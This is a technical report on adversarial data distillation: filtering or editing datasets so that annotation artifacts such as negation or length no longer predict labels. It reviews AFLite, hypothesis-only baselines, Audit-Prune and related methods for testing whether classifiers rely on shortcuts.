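# Adversarial data distillation for testing whether classifiers rely on artifacts

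## Artifacts, reliance, and what adversarial data distillation means

In this report, adversarial data distillation means reducing a large pool of examples to a small test set in which an accidental feature of the data no longer predicts the right answer. Its purpose is to find out whether a classifier has learned its task or relies on that feature. The term has no fixed meaning in the research literature, and several better-known techniques have similar names.

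A classifier is a program that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "tumour" or "no tumour" for an X-ray. Developers usually train it on labelled examples and then measure its accuracy on other examples from the same collection. If the way people gathered the data made an irrelevant feature correlate with the label, that correlation appears in both the training and test examples. A classifier that has learned to use the irrelevant feature can then score as well as one that has learned the relevant features, and sometimes better.

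An **artifact** is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset only because of how people collected or wrote the data. A **confounder** is a factor that influences both the input and the label, and so makes an irrelevant feature predictive. Suppose one hospital treats the sickest patients and its scanner prints a mark on each image. The hospital is the confounder, and the mark is an artifact that predicts illness. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) gives the example of instruments that staff use mainly for certain procedures or disease stages, and recommends collecting data so that every confounder varies within every class. The **cue** is the artifact under test, such as a negation word, a background, or a length.

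Other papers use different terms for artifacts. *HypoNLI* (2020) lists "annotation artifacts", "statistical irregularities" and "partial-input heuristics" as names for a single phenomenon, and *ShortcutProbe* (2025), which deals partly with images, uses the term "spurious attributes".

### The hypothesis-only result

Many of the experiments on artifacts use natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, *contradiction* if it is definitely false, and *neutral* if it might be true. For example, if the premise describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks and is talking to two men on a loading dock, the hypothesis that at least three people are on the dock is an entailment. The hypothesis that she sells the sticks to support her family is neutral,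 and the hypothesis that she takes no money for them is a contradiction.

SNLI, the first large English dataset for this task, holds about 570,000 such pairs. Its makers showed image captions to crowd workers, who wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. The hypothesis alone should not determine the label, so a classifier that never sees the premise should do about as well as guessing. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) by training fastText, a classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied genres, it reached 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common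 label. A model that receives only part of the input, when that part should not be enough to determine the label, is called a **partial-input baseline**. In the same year, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reported that hypothesis-only models did significantly better than always giving the most common label on six of ten datasets.

The clues came from the crowd workers' habits. Negation words such as "nobody" and "never" indicate contradictions, and so does "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a caption. Neutral hypotheses tend to be long, with a median of nine tokens (roughly, words), because writers add a cause or a purpose. In contrast, 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven tokens or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues attribute part of this to the annotation guidelines, where an example rewrote two dogs in a field as animals outdoors. Both "animal"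 and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of entailment.

Datasets written by language models also contain artifacts. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on items written by GPT-4. Artifacts also occur outside natural language inference. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined TruthfulQA, a benchmark that pairs a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. A simple classifier that never saw the question told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy and an AUC of 0.715, using six surface features of the answer, including negation, hedging and length. (AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing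 and 1 is perfect.) On HaluEval QA, a set of accurate and hallucinated answers, a classifier using the same six features reached an AUC of 0.973, partly because the hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3.

### When a correlation is an artifact

Namjoo and colleagues add a caution about their own result. The true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial, so negation partly belongs to the task. Correlation with the label is therefore not enough to make a feature an artifact, although the usual formal definition mentions nothing else. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, define a data artifact as a label *y* and an attribute value *a* for which

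P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y).

In other words, the label is more or less common among examples with the attribute than it is overall. A standard measure of how strong this association is is the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the attribute is present divided by the odds when it is absent, so 1 means no association. In MultiNLI, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 with the contradiction label.

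The word "amazing" in film reviews also satisfies the inequality, but researchers disagree about whether it is an artifact. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single feature should carry any information about the label, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence and would not decide on that word alone. They grant that using the word makes sense if the goal is only to sort reviews accurately. Ravuru and Srivastava, by contrast, treat sentiment words as what the task measures. This disagreement is about what the task is, so no statistic computed from the data can settle it, and whoever specifies the task has to say which features a classifier may use.

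Gardner and colleagues also give a small model of how artifacts arise. Start with two equally common labels and a feature that carries no information about them, so that P(Y = 1 | feature) = 0.5. Now let a writer discard an example with probability *r* whenever the feature occurs with label 0, and draw another one instead. Examples with the feature and label 1 always survive, while those with label 0 survive with probability 1 − r, so among the surviving examples with the feature

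P(Y = 1 | feature) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0.5, a feature that carried no information now goes with label 1 two times in three. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula, so more data from the same writers does nothing to dilute the artifact. It only makes it easier to detect. The test statistic for an observed proportion p̂ against an expected p₀ is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

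which grows with the square root of *n*. A proportion of 0.55 where 0.5 was due gives z = 1 in a hundred occurrences, which is nothing, and z = 10 in ten thousand. Applied to SNLI, the test flags far more words than earlier analyses did, down to "for" and "to", which lean towards neutral.

### What the data contain and what the model uses

**Reliance** is a property of a trained model rather than a dataset. A model relies on a cue if its output changes when the cue changes and everything relevant to the label stays the same. The classifier being tested for reliance is the **target model**.

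Researchers have often gone from showing that a dataset contains artifacts to claiming that models rely on them. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into the examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. DIIN, one of the strongest inference models of the time, scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is consistent with that conclusion, but the second group could also be harder for unrelated reasons, and 72.7% is still far above the one-third accuracy expected by chance.

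In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) object that a partial-input baseline is a different model from the target model, so its score shows that there was a correlation to learn but not what the target model learned. In tests on ten datasets, they randomly swapped premises and other parts of inputs and found that reliance depended mainly on the dataset.

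Ravuru and Srivastava provide the clearest evidence that a cue can predict labels in a dataset without a model relying on it. They took ten cues that predict labels in MultiNLI, had a language model edit each cue out of real examples while preserving the relation between the sentences, and measured how much the target model's probabilities changed. BERT, an older language model that they had trained for the task, relied on nine of the ten. RoBERTa, a close relative with more extensive pretraining, relied on six. The cue that neither model relied on, "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had an odds ratio of 10.01, several times that of "never" alone. A premise with "always" and a hypothesis with "never" often do contradict each other, which may be part of the explanation. A strong association in the data is therefore a reason to test whether a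 model relies on a cue, but it doesn't establish that the model does.

### The two-by-two grid

Sorting the examples by label and by whether the cue is present shows what such a test needs. For example, a dataset might have 10,000 items, half of them positive, and a cue that agrees with the label in 95% of cases.

| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct label positive** | 4,750 | 250 |
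| **Correct label negative** | 250 | 4,750 |

The 500 items in the two small cells are **cue-conflict examples**, in which the cue points to one label but the correct label is the other. A classifier that uses only the cue gets 95% on a random test and 0% on these 500 items. A classifier that uses the content and is right 90% of the time, whatever the cue, gets 90% on both. The cue-only classifier therefore scores five points higher than the other on the random test but 90 points lower on the cue-conflict examples.

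Real classifiers tend to rely partly on the cue and partly on the content. A model that follows the cue on a random half of the items and uses the content on the rest scores 92.5% on the random test, which looks good, but 45% on the cue-conflict items.

The 500 items make up a **stress set**, a test set built to contain a chosen difficulty regardless of how often it occurs in use. The procedure begins with a large pool because a random test of 1,000 items would contain only about 50 cue-conflict examples, and a score of 90% on 50 items has a standard error of about four points. In a set made up entirely of cue-conflict items, the cue still predicts the label perfectly, but in reverse, so a rule that reads the cue and gives the opposite answer would score 100%. To prevent this, the set can include 250 items from each of the four cells. Both cue-reading rules then score 50%, and the content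 reader still scores 90%.

Waterbirds, a well-known grid of this kind in image research, combines landbirds and waterbirds with land and water backgrounds. The mismatched pairs are deliberately rare (*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation*, 2023). According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023), a model trained in the ordinary way averaged 97.3% accuracy but reached only 63.2% in its worst cell. A classifier like the mixed one above would produce that pattern.

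*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses the same grid of class and confounder, and acknowledges that it is a simplification. Background colour and object size have no natural "present" or "absent", so the study assigns those values arbitrarily. It also considers one confounder at a time, although several may act at once.

### Other meanings of "distillation"

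In machine learning, "distillation" most often means knowledge distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to copy a larger teacher. "Adversarial distillation" has several meanings. The survey *Knowledge Distillation* (2020) applies it to methods that use a generative adversarial network, a pair of models in which one produces data and the other tries to tell it from real data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) includes under the term methods that synthesise training data when the teacher's own data are unavailable. In security, the phrase has lately been used for training another model on a leading model's outputs without authorization, as in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

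Another family of methods aims for robustness against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to make a classifier err. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one outputs. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) reports that a later attack seems to defeat it. Newer methods, which *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge* (2024) reviews, try to transfer a robust teacher network's resistance to a compact student network.

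Dataset distillation is the most similar method, since it also turns a large dataset into a small one. In *Dataset Distillation*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2018) compressed the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into ten synthetic images that can stand in for the original training set. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) does something similar but also aims to make the resulting model resist attack. Both methods produce a *training* set, and a set that teaches a model what the full data would have taught will presumably teach it the same artifacts. Adversarial data distillation, as this report uses the term, produces a *test* set of readable, correctly labelled examples in which the artifact fails to predict the label.

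### The common procedure

The methods use quite different tools but follow the same steps. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) carried out all of these steps on a small scale in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*.

1. **Candidate pool.** This is the stock of real or generated examples from which the test set will come. Srikanth and Rudinger used the test portions of SNLI and of δ-SNLI, a related dataset in which a third sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

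2. **Adversary model.** A model selects, rejects or generates the test examples. Theirs were a RoBERTa model that saw only part of the input and a bag-of-words classifier. They kept the examples that at least one of these labelled correctly, as the likeliest to contain artifacts.

3. **Selection or editing.** Some methods only choose among existing items. AFLite, which Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) study in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, discards those whose labels simple classifiers predict too easily. Others change the items. For SNLI, Srikanth and Rudinger left the hypothesis alone and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis had a girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, walking the ox, and the new one put her on its back in the Sahara, so a contradiction became an entailment. An example and an edited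 version that differ, as far as possible, in one feature form a **counterfactual pair**.

4. **Label check.** An edit can miss its target, and an item that defeats a model may simply have the wrong label. One of the two researchers made all 600 edits, and the other labelled the results without seeing either the old label or the intended one. Their agreement, on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.78 for SNLI and 0.76 for δ-SNLI.

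5. **Reading of the score.** A hypothesis-only model gives the same answer before and after the edit, so it must now fail every SNLI item that it had got right. The target model, a RoBERTa that saw the whole input, had no such constraint. If its errors gather in one class of inputs and have the same cause, that class is a **failure mode**.

On the edited SNLI items, the target model scored between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible label changes. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that the model uses the premise, which looks sound for those five changes. They also describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it scored 42% on the 50 examples where a neutral pair became an entailment. The model may have relied on the hypothesis in those cases, or the new entailments may have been hard to recognize. We can't tell which from the score alone without further controls.

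## Filtering a dataset by how easily shallow models predict its labels

A dataset designer can filter a candidate pool by discarding the items whose labels a weak classifier can predict. If a model too simple to do the task keeps getting an item right, something in the item probably gives the label away. The designer doesn't need to know which cue is responsible. Most of the method's problems arise because only some adversary models are too simple to do the task.

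Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known filter of this kind, AFLite (for "lightweight adversarial filtering"), in *WINOGRANDE*. They wanted a much larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In one puzzle, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions in such pairs, and other workers approved about 53,000 of them.

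The writers had instructions to avoid giveaway word associations, but their questions still contained some patterns. In one pair, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A program can solve both by matching the positive word to the thing the monkey loves and the negative word to the thing he ignores. Counting words would not expose this pattern, because no single word predicts the answer. AFLite detected it and cut the pool to 12,282 questions.

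### How AFLite scores an item

The procedure has six steps.

1. Compute an embedding for every item, which is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from the text or image. The network first trains briefly on a small part of the data, and the designer then sets that part aside for good. The embeddings stay fixed from here on, which keeps the method cheap.
2. Split the items at random into a training part of *t* items and a held-out part. Do this *m* times.
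3. For each split, train a linear classifier on the embeddings of the training part and let it predict the held-out labels. (A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off.)
4. Give each item a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
5. Remove the *k* items with the highest scores, leaving in any that score below a threshold τ.
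6. Repeat from step 2 on the remaining items. Stop when fewer than *k* items reach τ, or when the set has shrunk to a chosen size *n*.

For SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues used 64 splits, 50,000 training items, slices of 10,000 and a threshold of 0.75. They also supplied the theory that the WinoGrande paper lacked. The quantity that the filter tries to reduce is the *representation bias* of an embedding Φ in a set of items S, for a family of classifiers M:

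R(Φ, S, M) = E_T [ accuracy of M_T on T ].

Here T is a randomly chosen held-out subset of S, M_T is a classifier from the family that has trained on everything in S except T, and E_T is the average over all choices of T. Ideally one would find the subset of at least *n* items with the lowest R, but there are far too many subsets to try. If all held-out subsets have the same size and are equally likely, though, the average can be rearranged item by item:

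R(Φ, S, M) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ p(i),

where p(i) is the expected predictability score of item *i* and |S| is the number of items. Removing the items with the highest scores is then the obvious way to bring R down. It is a greedy shortcut with no guarantee of reaching the minimum, because every removal changes the scores of the items that remain.

### One round on six items

This example uses six invented inference items. To keep the arithmetic short, each item's embedding is a single number, *x*, which roughly tracks how negative the hypothesis sounds.

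| Item | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | *x* | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A man is eating lunch. | Nobody is eating. | contradiction | 9 | 3 of 3 |
| B | A dog runs along a beach. | The dog never moves. | contradiction | 8 | 3 of 3 |
| C | Two women are swimming. | Two women are driving. | contradiction | 3 | 0 of 3 |
| D | A girl plays a violin on stage. | A girl makes music. | entailment | 1 | 3 of 3 |
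| E | A man mends a bicycle in the street. | A man is outdoors. | entailment | 2 | 3 of 3 |
| F | A boy sits alone on a bench. | The boy lacks company. | entailment | 4 | 1 of 3 |

The classifier averages *x* for each label in its training part and puts the cut-off halfway between the two averages. There are nine ways to hold out one item of each label, so the example uses all nine splits instead of random ones, and each item gets three predictions. In the split that holds out A and F, the remaining contradictions, B and C, average 5.5 and the remaining entailments, D and E, average 1.5, so the cut-off is 3.5. A and F both lie above it, so the classifier calls both contradictions, which is right for A and wrong for F.

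Over the nine splits, 13 of 18 predictions are correct, so the representation bias is 0.72. With *k* = 2 and τ = 0.75, four items tie for removal. Suppose the filter removes A and D. With only B, C, E and F left, the classifier gets 3 of 8 predictions right in the second round. B, E and F now score one half and C scores zero, all below the threshold, so the filter stops.

B and E stayed in the dataset although they fit the pattern about as well as A and D did. Their scores fell because the items from which the classifier had learned the pattern were gone. An item's predictability therefore depends on what else is in the dataset. A filter that scored every item once and removed all the high scorers would have discarded B and E unnecessarily.

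The filter also uses no information about what *x* measures, so it would have treated the items the same way if *x* had tracked how much the hypothesis actually conflicts with the premise.

### What the drop in accuracy measures

The main results date from 2020 and concern models that are now several generations old. On SNLI, AFLite cut the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000, using RoBERTa embeddings and a strict filtering threshold.

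| | Full SNLI | Random subset of equal size | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| Human annotators | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The random subset shows that having less training data accounts for only about four of RoBERTa's 30 lost points. Repeated filtering also matters, because when Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of items in a single pass, using one model's predictions, RoBERTa still scored 72.1% on the remaining items. Filtering with a much weaker adversary, an older network called ESIM with fixed word vectors, lowered RoBERTa's score only to 78.9%. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the filter kept 40% of the images, and the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a leading image classifier of the time, fell from 84.4% to 63.5%. With a random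 40% of the images, its accuracy was 78.8%.

Le Bras and colleagues interpret these drops as a sign that benchmark scores had been inflated, which is a fair conclusion about benchmarks. But each model in the table was trained and tested on the same version of the data, so the drop measures how much the dataset had allowed a model to gain from predictable items. Measuring how much any particular RoBERTa, trained in the ordinary way and put to use, relied on those items would instead require keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the test.

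In WinoGrande, RoBERTa's accuracy on the filtered test questions depended heavily on its training data. It scored 79.1%, compared with 94.0% for people, after training on 40,938 questions, most of which the filter had removed from the benchmark. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it only on the 9,248 questions that had passed the filter, it did no better than chance. Training on 10,234 questions from the larger set was enough for 74.7% on the same test, so the smaller number of training questions can't explain the drop.

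So RoBERTa learned something from the discarded questions that helped it answer the questions the filter had kept. Some artifacts may have survived in the test set, or training on a small, uniformly hard set may have failed. A third possible explanation, and the main objection to AFLite, is that many of the discarded questions were good examples of the task.

### Items that are easy for good reasons

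Le Bras and colleagues first tested the filter on artificial data. They arranged points in concentric circles and labeled each point by its circle, so that no straight line could separate the classes. Then they added extra features that revealed the label to 75% of the points, so a linear classifier could succeed only by using this artifact. Filtering removed the artifact and left most of the task intact. On the most widely separated circles, the linear classifier's score fell from 83.5% to 50.7%, while the score of a classifier able to draw curved boundaries fell from 97.0% to 90.7%.

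This worked because the linear classifier had no other way to predict the labels. On SNLI, however, the embeddings come from a RoBERTa model already trained on a tenth of the data, so a linear classifier on top of them can do part of the real task. An item may get a high score because it contains an artifact or because it is a sound but easy example, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone.

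The published examples of discarded items include both kinds. One pairs a dog catching a treat with the hypothesis that the cat is *not* catching one, labelled a contradiction, which looks like the negation artifact. Another pairs a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand with "A man smiles", labelled an entailment. That item is sound, and a classifier that failed it would have a serious problem that the filtered test could no longer detect.

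Some of the retained items have doubtful labels. In one, an older gentleman speaks at a podium, and the statement that a man is giving a speech is labeled only possibly true. In another, a child kicks the ball towards the goal, and "A player passing the ball in a soccer game" is labeled a contradiction. Wrong or debatable labels are hard to predict, so a filter that keeps hard items will tend to collect them.

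The fall in human accuracy from 88.1% to 77.8% fits this explanation. Le Bras and colleagues calculated these figures by comparing the five existing annotator labels for each SNLI validation item with the official label, not by giving people the filtered test. A lower figure therefore means that the original annotators disagreed more. They acknowledge that the filter may remove "genuinely easy examples", and suggest that later methods also track human performance before and after filtering.

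Some evidence suggests that AFLite removes artifacts from real data. A RoBERTa model trained on a more lightly filtered SNLI did better on HANS, a test set in which the two sentences share their words whether or not the first entails the second. On the three kinds of examples without entailment, it scored 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5%, compared with 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% after training on all of SNLI. Training on a random subset of the same size gave still lower scores. On some other tests, training on the filtered data gave no gain or a small loss. The filter seems to have weakened the word-overlap cue, among other things, but we can't tell how much of the 30-point drop came from removing artifacts and how much from losing easy items.

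WinoGrande's own measure of success also doesn't show whether AFLite removed biased questions or merely easy ones. Sakaguchi and colleagues compared the embeddings of questions whose answer was the first option with those whose answer was the second, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. AFLite reduced the divergence from 2.53 to 0.12, while random removal reduced it only to 2.51 and a filter based on single words to 2.42. But AFLite chose which questions to remove using these same embeddings, so a large reduction would be expected in either case.

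The outcome also depends on the adversary model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) applied AFLite to existing validation sets with adversaries of different strengths. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the items, and stronger adversaries tended to remove more in that round. On two commonsense datasets, a stronger adversary also left fewer items at the end, but SNLI and MultiNLI showed no consistent pattern.

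The SNLI results illustrate the worry about fairness in that title. RoBERTa beat BERT by 1.3 points on the full dataset, by 5.6 points on the set filtered with RoBERTa embeddings, and by 9.6 points on the set filtered with BERT embeddings. The ranking stayed the same, but BERT fell furthest behind on the set it had helped to build. A designer comparing several target models should probably choose an adversary unrelated to all of them. Selecting items directly on a target model's own errors makes the problem worse.

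### Showing the adversary only what should not suffice

If the adversary can do part of the task, one remedy is to hide the part of the input that the task requires. Any predictions it then makes are based on information that the benchmark was not meant to test. Two recent methods use this approach, which turns a partial-input baseline into a filter.

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025, since revised), Brown, Yang and colleagues apply this approach to benchmarks that ask language models about images and videos. Their Test-set Stress-Test splits a benchmark's questions into five parts. They train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text and answers of four parts and have it answer the fifth without any image. They repeat this until every question has a score from a model that wasn't trained on it. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model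 assigns to the correct option. For a numerical question, it measures how close the model's answer is to the correct one.

The probe trains on the test set because many benchmarks have no training set and a small test set can have accidental patterns of its own. Comparing the model's scores before and after this training separates what it could already predict from what it could learn from the benchmark's patterns.

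| Benchmark | Before training | Held-out score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions on indoor videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and position in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (university-level questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

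(The gains are calculated from unrounded scores.) The questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench are built from templates, and the probe could have picked up patterns in their answers. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases, and bookcases in 0 of 42. Dishwashers are all about the same size, so a model can estimate the size of one without seeing it.

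GPT-4o seems to have used knowledge from its original training when it correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without seeing the image. That score makes MMMU's leak look worse than VSI-Bench's, but the probe learned almost nothing from the other MMMU questions. This result depends a little on the scoring rule, since the probe gained 5.4 points on MMMU, about as much as on MMStar, when scored by its top answer instead of by probability.

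The companion filter, Iterative Bias Pruning, follows AFLite's loop. It removes a batch of the highest-scoring questions, reruns the probe on the rest, and repeats until it has removed a set number or no score exceeds a threshold. Brown and colleagues judge the result by LLaVA-Video-7B's *vision-blind gap*, the video model's score with the video minus its score without it. They compare every filter with random removal of the same number of questions. The model had trained on separate questions made with the same templates, and it stayed fixed while the test changed, so this evaluation comes closer to testing a target model than AFLite's retraining did.

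| Questions removed from VSI-Bench | Share removed | Vision-blind gap | Gap after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 | n/a |
| By pruning multiple-choice and numerical questions separately | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| By pruning within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| By hand-written rules for each question type | 54% | 16.7 | 12.4 |

The hand-written rules, which use answer statistics such as how close an object's size is to its category average, did better than the algorithm. Brown and colleagues used them to produce the version they released, VSI-Bench-Debiased. On it, the model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video. Some of the fall in the score without video follows from how they chose the questions. The comparison with random removal is better evidence, since it shows that the gap between the two scores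 widened because of which questions were removed, not how many.

MMMU served as a negative control because it contains little for the filter to find, so filtering should achieve nothing. Removing the 100 questions with the largest gains moved the gap of another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, from 6.7 to 7.5. In 1,000 random removals of the same size, the gap ranged from 4.62 to 8.75, so the filter did no better than chance, as predicted. Brown and colleagues rightly call this control weak. The same model's gap also barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased, where the filter was supposed to work, so this model may just be poorly suited to detecting a difference.

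Even when the adversary can't see the image, the choice of adversary affects which questions are removed. Brown and colleagues also built a probe from hand-made features and decision trees. Together, the two probes selected 1,132 questions for removal, of which 68 were selected by both. The probes ranked questions by slightly different scores, which may explain part of the disagreement. But replacing Qwen2-7B with another language model also changed about 40% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions. Brown and colleagues conclude that "there is no single correct pruned set". They did not run the probe again on the set they released.

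### Six known features instead of an embedding

Audit-Prune, the method of Namjoo and colleagues, restricts the adversary further, to the six surface features they had used to distinguish true from false TruthfulQA answers. No combination of these features amounts to knowledge of whether an answer is true, so the filter can't treat such knowledge as an artifact. However, it can find only the cues that someone thought to list.

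The version of TruthfulQA they used has 790 answer pairs, and Audit-Prune removes whole pairs. It fits a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to the six features and then gives each pair *i* the score

bᵢ = Σ_f |β_f| · |Δz_{i,f}| · 1{Δz_{i,f} · Δz̄_f > 0}.

The sum runs over the features *f*, and β_f is the classifier's weight on feature *f*. For pair *i*, Δz_{i,f} is the true answer's value of the feature minus the false answer's, in standard deviations. Δz̄_f is the average of Δz_{i,f} over all pairs. The last factor is 1 if Δz_{i,f} and Δz̄_f have the same sign and 0 otherwise.

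Suppose that negation has a weight of 0.8 and that true answers contain more of it on average. A pair whose true answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negation than its false answer gets 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 points from this feature. A pair whose false answer has more negation gets no points from it, so it is more likely to stay in the dataset. The method therefore tends to keep cue-conflict examples, in which the cue favors the false answer, and to remove the examples that outweigh them, in which the cue favors the true answer.

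After each removal, Audit-Prune refits the classifier and checks by cross-validation how well the features still separate true from false answers. It stops removing pairs when the AUC falls to a preset level, here 0.53. Unlike AFLite, it then goes back through the removed pairs and restores each one it can without raising the AUC above that level. This brought back 89 pairs, leaving 476 of the 790. Ranking the pairs only once and removing them in that order never got the AUC below 0.583, so repeated scoring was important here too.

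In Audit-Prune's final set, the six features separate true from false answers with an AUC of 0.528, down from 0.715. For sets of the same size, the AUC was 0.603 after AFLite and 0.715 after random removal. Namjoo and colleagues point out that their advantage is unsurprising, since their method targets the six features used in the comparison, while AFLite removes whatever is easy to predict from an embedding. The comparison shows that a general filter can leave a known cue largely in place, but not that Audit-Prune's set has fewer artifacts overall.

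Even when the AUC is only 0.528, a classifier can still learn from the remaining cues. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the negation, hedging and length that usually mark a true one. A classifier that used only the six features chose the wrong answer in all 131 pairs, whether it was trained on the full TruthfulQA or the cleaned version. The cues in the cleaned set evidently still pointed slightly in the same direction as in the full set, and only a cue's direction matters when a classifier chooses between two answers.

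Classifiers built on the text embeddings of nine language models fared better. After training on the cleaned set, eight of the nine improved on the new pairs, and five of those improvements were statistically significant. One built on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

The pruning also changed the benchmark's mix of topics. It kept 1 of 10 questions on politics, 6 of 22 on superstitions and 6 of 21 on myths and fairy tales, but all 11 that depend on the speaker's location. Negation is partly a natural feature of questions about superstitions, so a filter that treats it as an artifact will remove many of them. The ranking of fourteen language models stayed roughly the same on the smaller set, with a rank correlation of 0.915 (1 means an identical order), and some random subsets of that size preserved the ranking less well. The original questions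 are still the better choice for testing superstitions in particular.

### Making a cue useless or making it misleading

All of these filters are meant to reduce a cue's predictive value to zero. In the two-by-two grid of label and cue, they remove examples from the two large cells until all four are about the same size. The alternative is to keep only the cue-conflict examples, on which a classifier that uses only the cue scores worse than chance.

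Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, argue for the second course, but they also remove the cue-conflict examples from the training set and keep only such examples in the test set. They argue that filtering never removes every artifact, and that a model can still use the subtle ones left in the filtered data, where its reliance on them is hard to measure. Training a model on data full of artifacts, then testing it on examples where those artifacts fail to predict the label, makes that reliance visible.

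Since they don't start from a named cue, they need a way to guess which items are "biased", meaning that an artifact points to the right label, and which are "anti-biased". They try three, each using a small RoBERTa as the adversary model:

- **Difficulty during training.** Record the probability that the adversary gives the correct label after each pass through the data. The items with the lowest average count as anti-biased.
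- **Difficulty from partial input.** Do the same with an adversary that sees only part of the input, such as the hypothesis.
- **Minority labels.** Group the items into ten clusters by their embeddings. An item whose label differs from the commonest one in its cluster counts as anti-biased, because most items that resemble it have another label.

A larger RoBERTa then trained on the biased items alone. With the clustering method, its accuracy on the anti-biased part of MultiNLI was 50.5%, compared with 71.9% after training on a random sample of the same size. On QQP, where the task is to say whether two questions are duplicates, it scored 31.3%, compared with 71.8%. QQP has only two labels, so 31.3% is well below chance. On the ordinary test sets, models trained on biased items lost only two to four points, so what they had learned does work on typical items.

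The low scores are hard to interpret because items that are hard for a small RoBERTa tend to be hard for a large one too, whatever the reason, possibly including wrong labels. On Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to defeat earlier models, the large RoBERTa scored only 14.8% on the items that were difficult during training, even after training on the full dataset. That score may be due more to how Reif and Schwartz picked the items than to artifacts. Comparing a model trained on biased data with one trained on random data is more informative. Both models are tested on the same items, so wrong labels in the test set alone can't explain a gap of 20 or 40 points.

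HANS provides an independent check because the adversary was not used to select its examples. On the HANS items where the first sentence does not entail the second, accuracy fell from 56.5% after training on all of MultiNLI to 2.9% after training on the biased part. The clusters had evidently captured the word-overlap cue even though no one had specified it.

One can object that the test is unfair because, if a cue and the real content both predict every label in the training data, the data don't determine which of them is the task. Reif and Schwartz answer that biased items still contain the relevant features and that better training methods might use them, though the two existing methods they tried gained less than three points. They also found that restoring 20% of the anti-biased items closed about half of the gap to the original score, but restoring 70% still did not close it completely.

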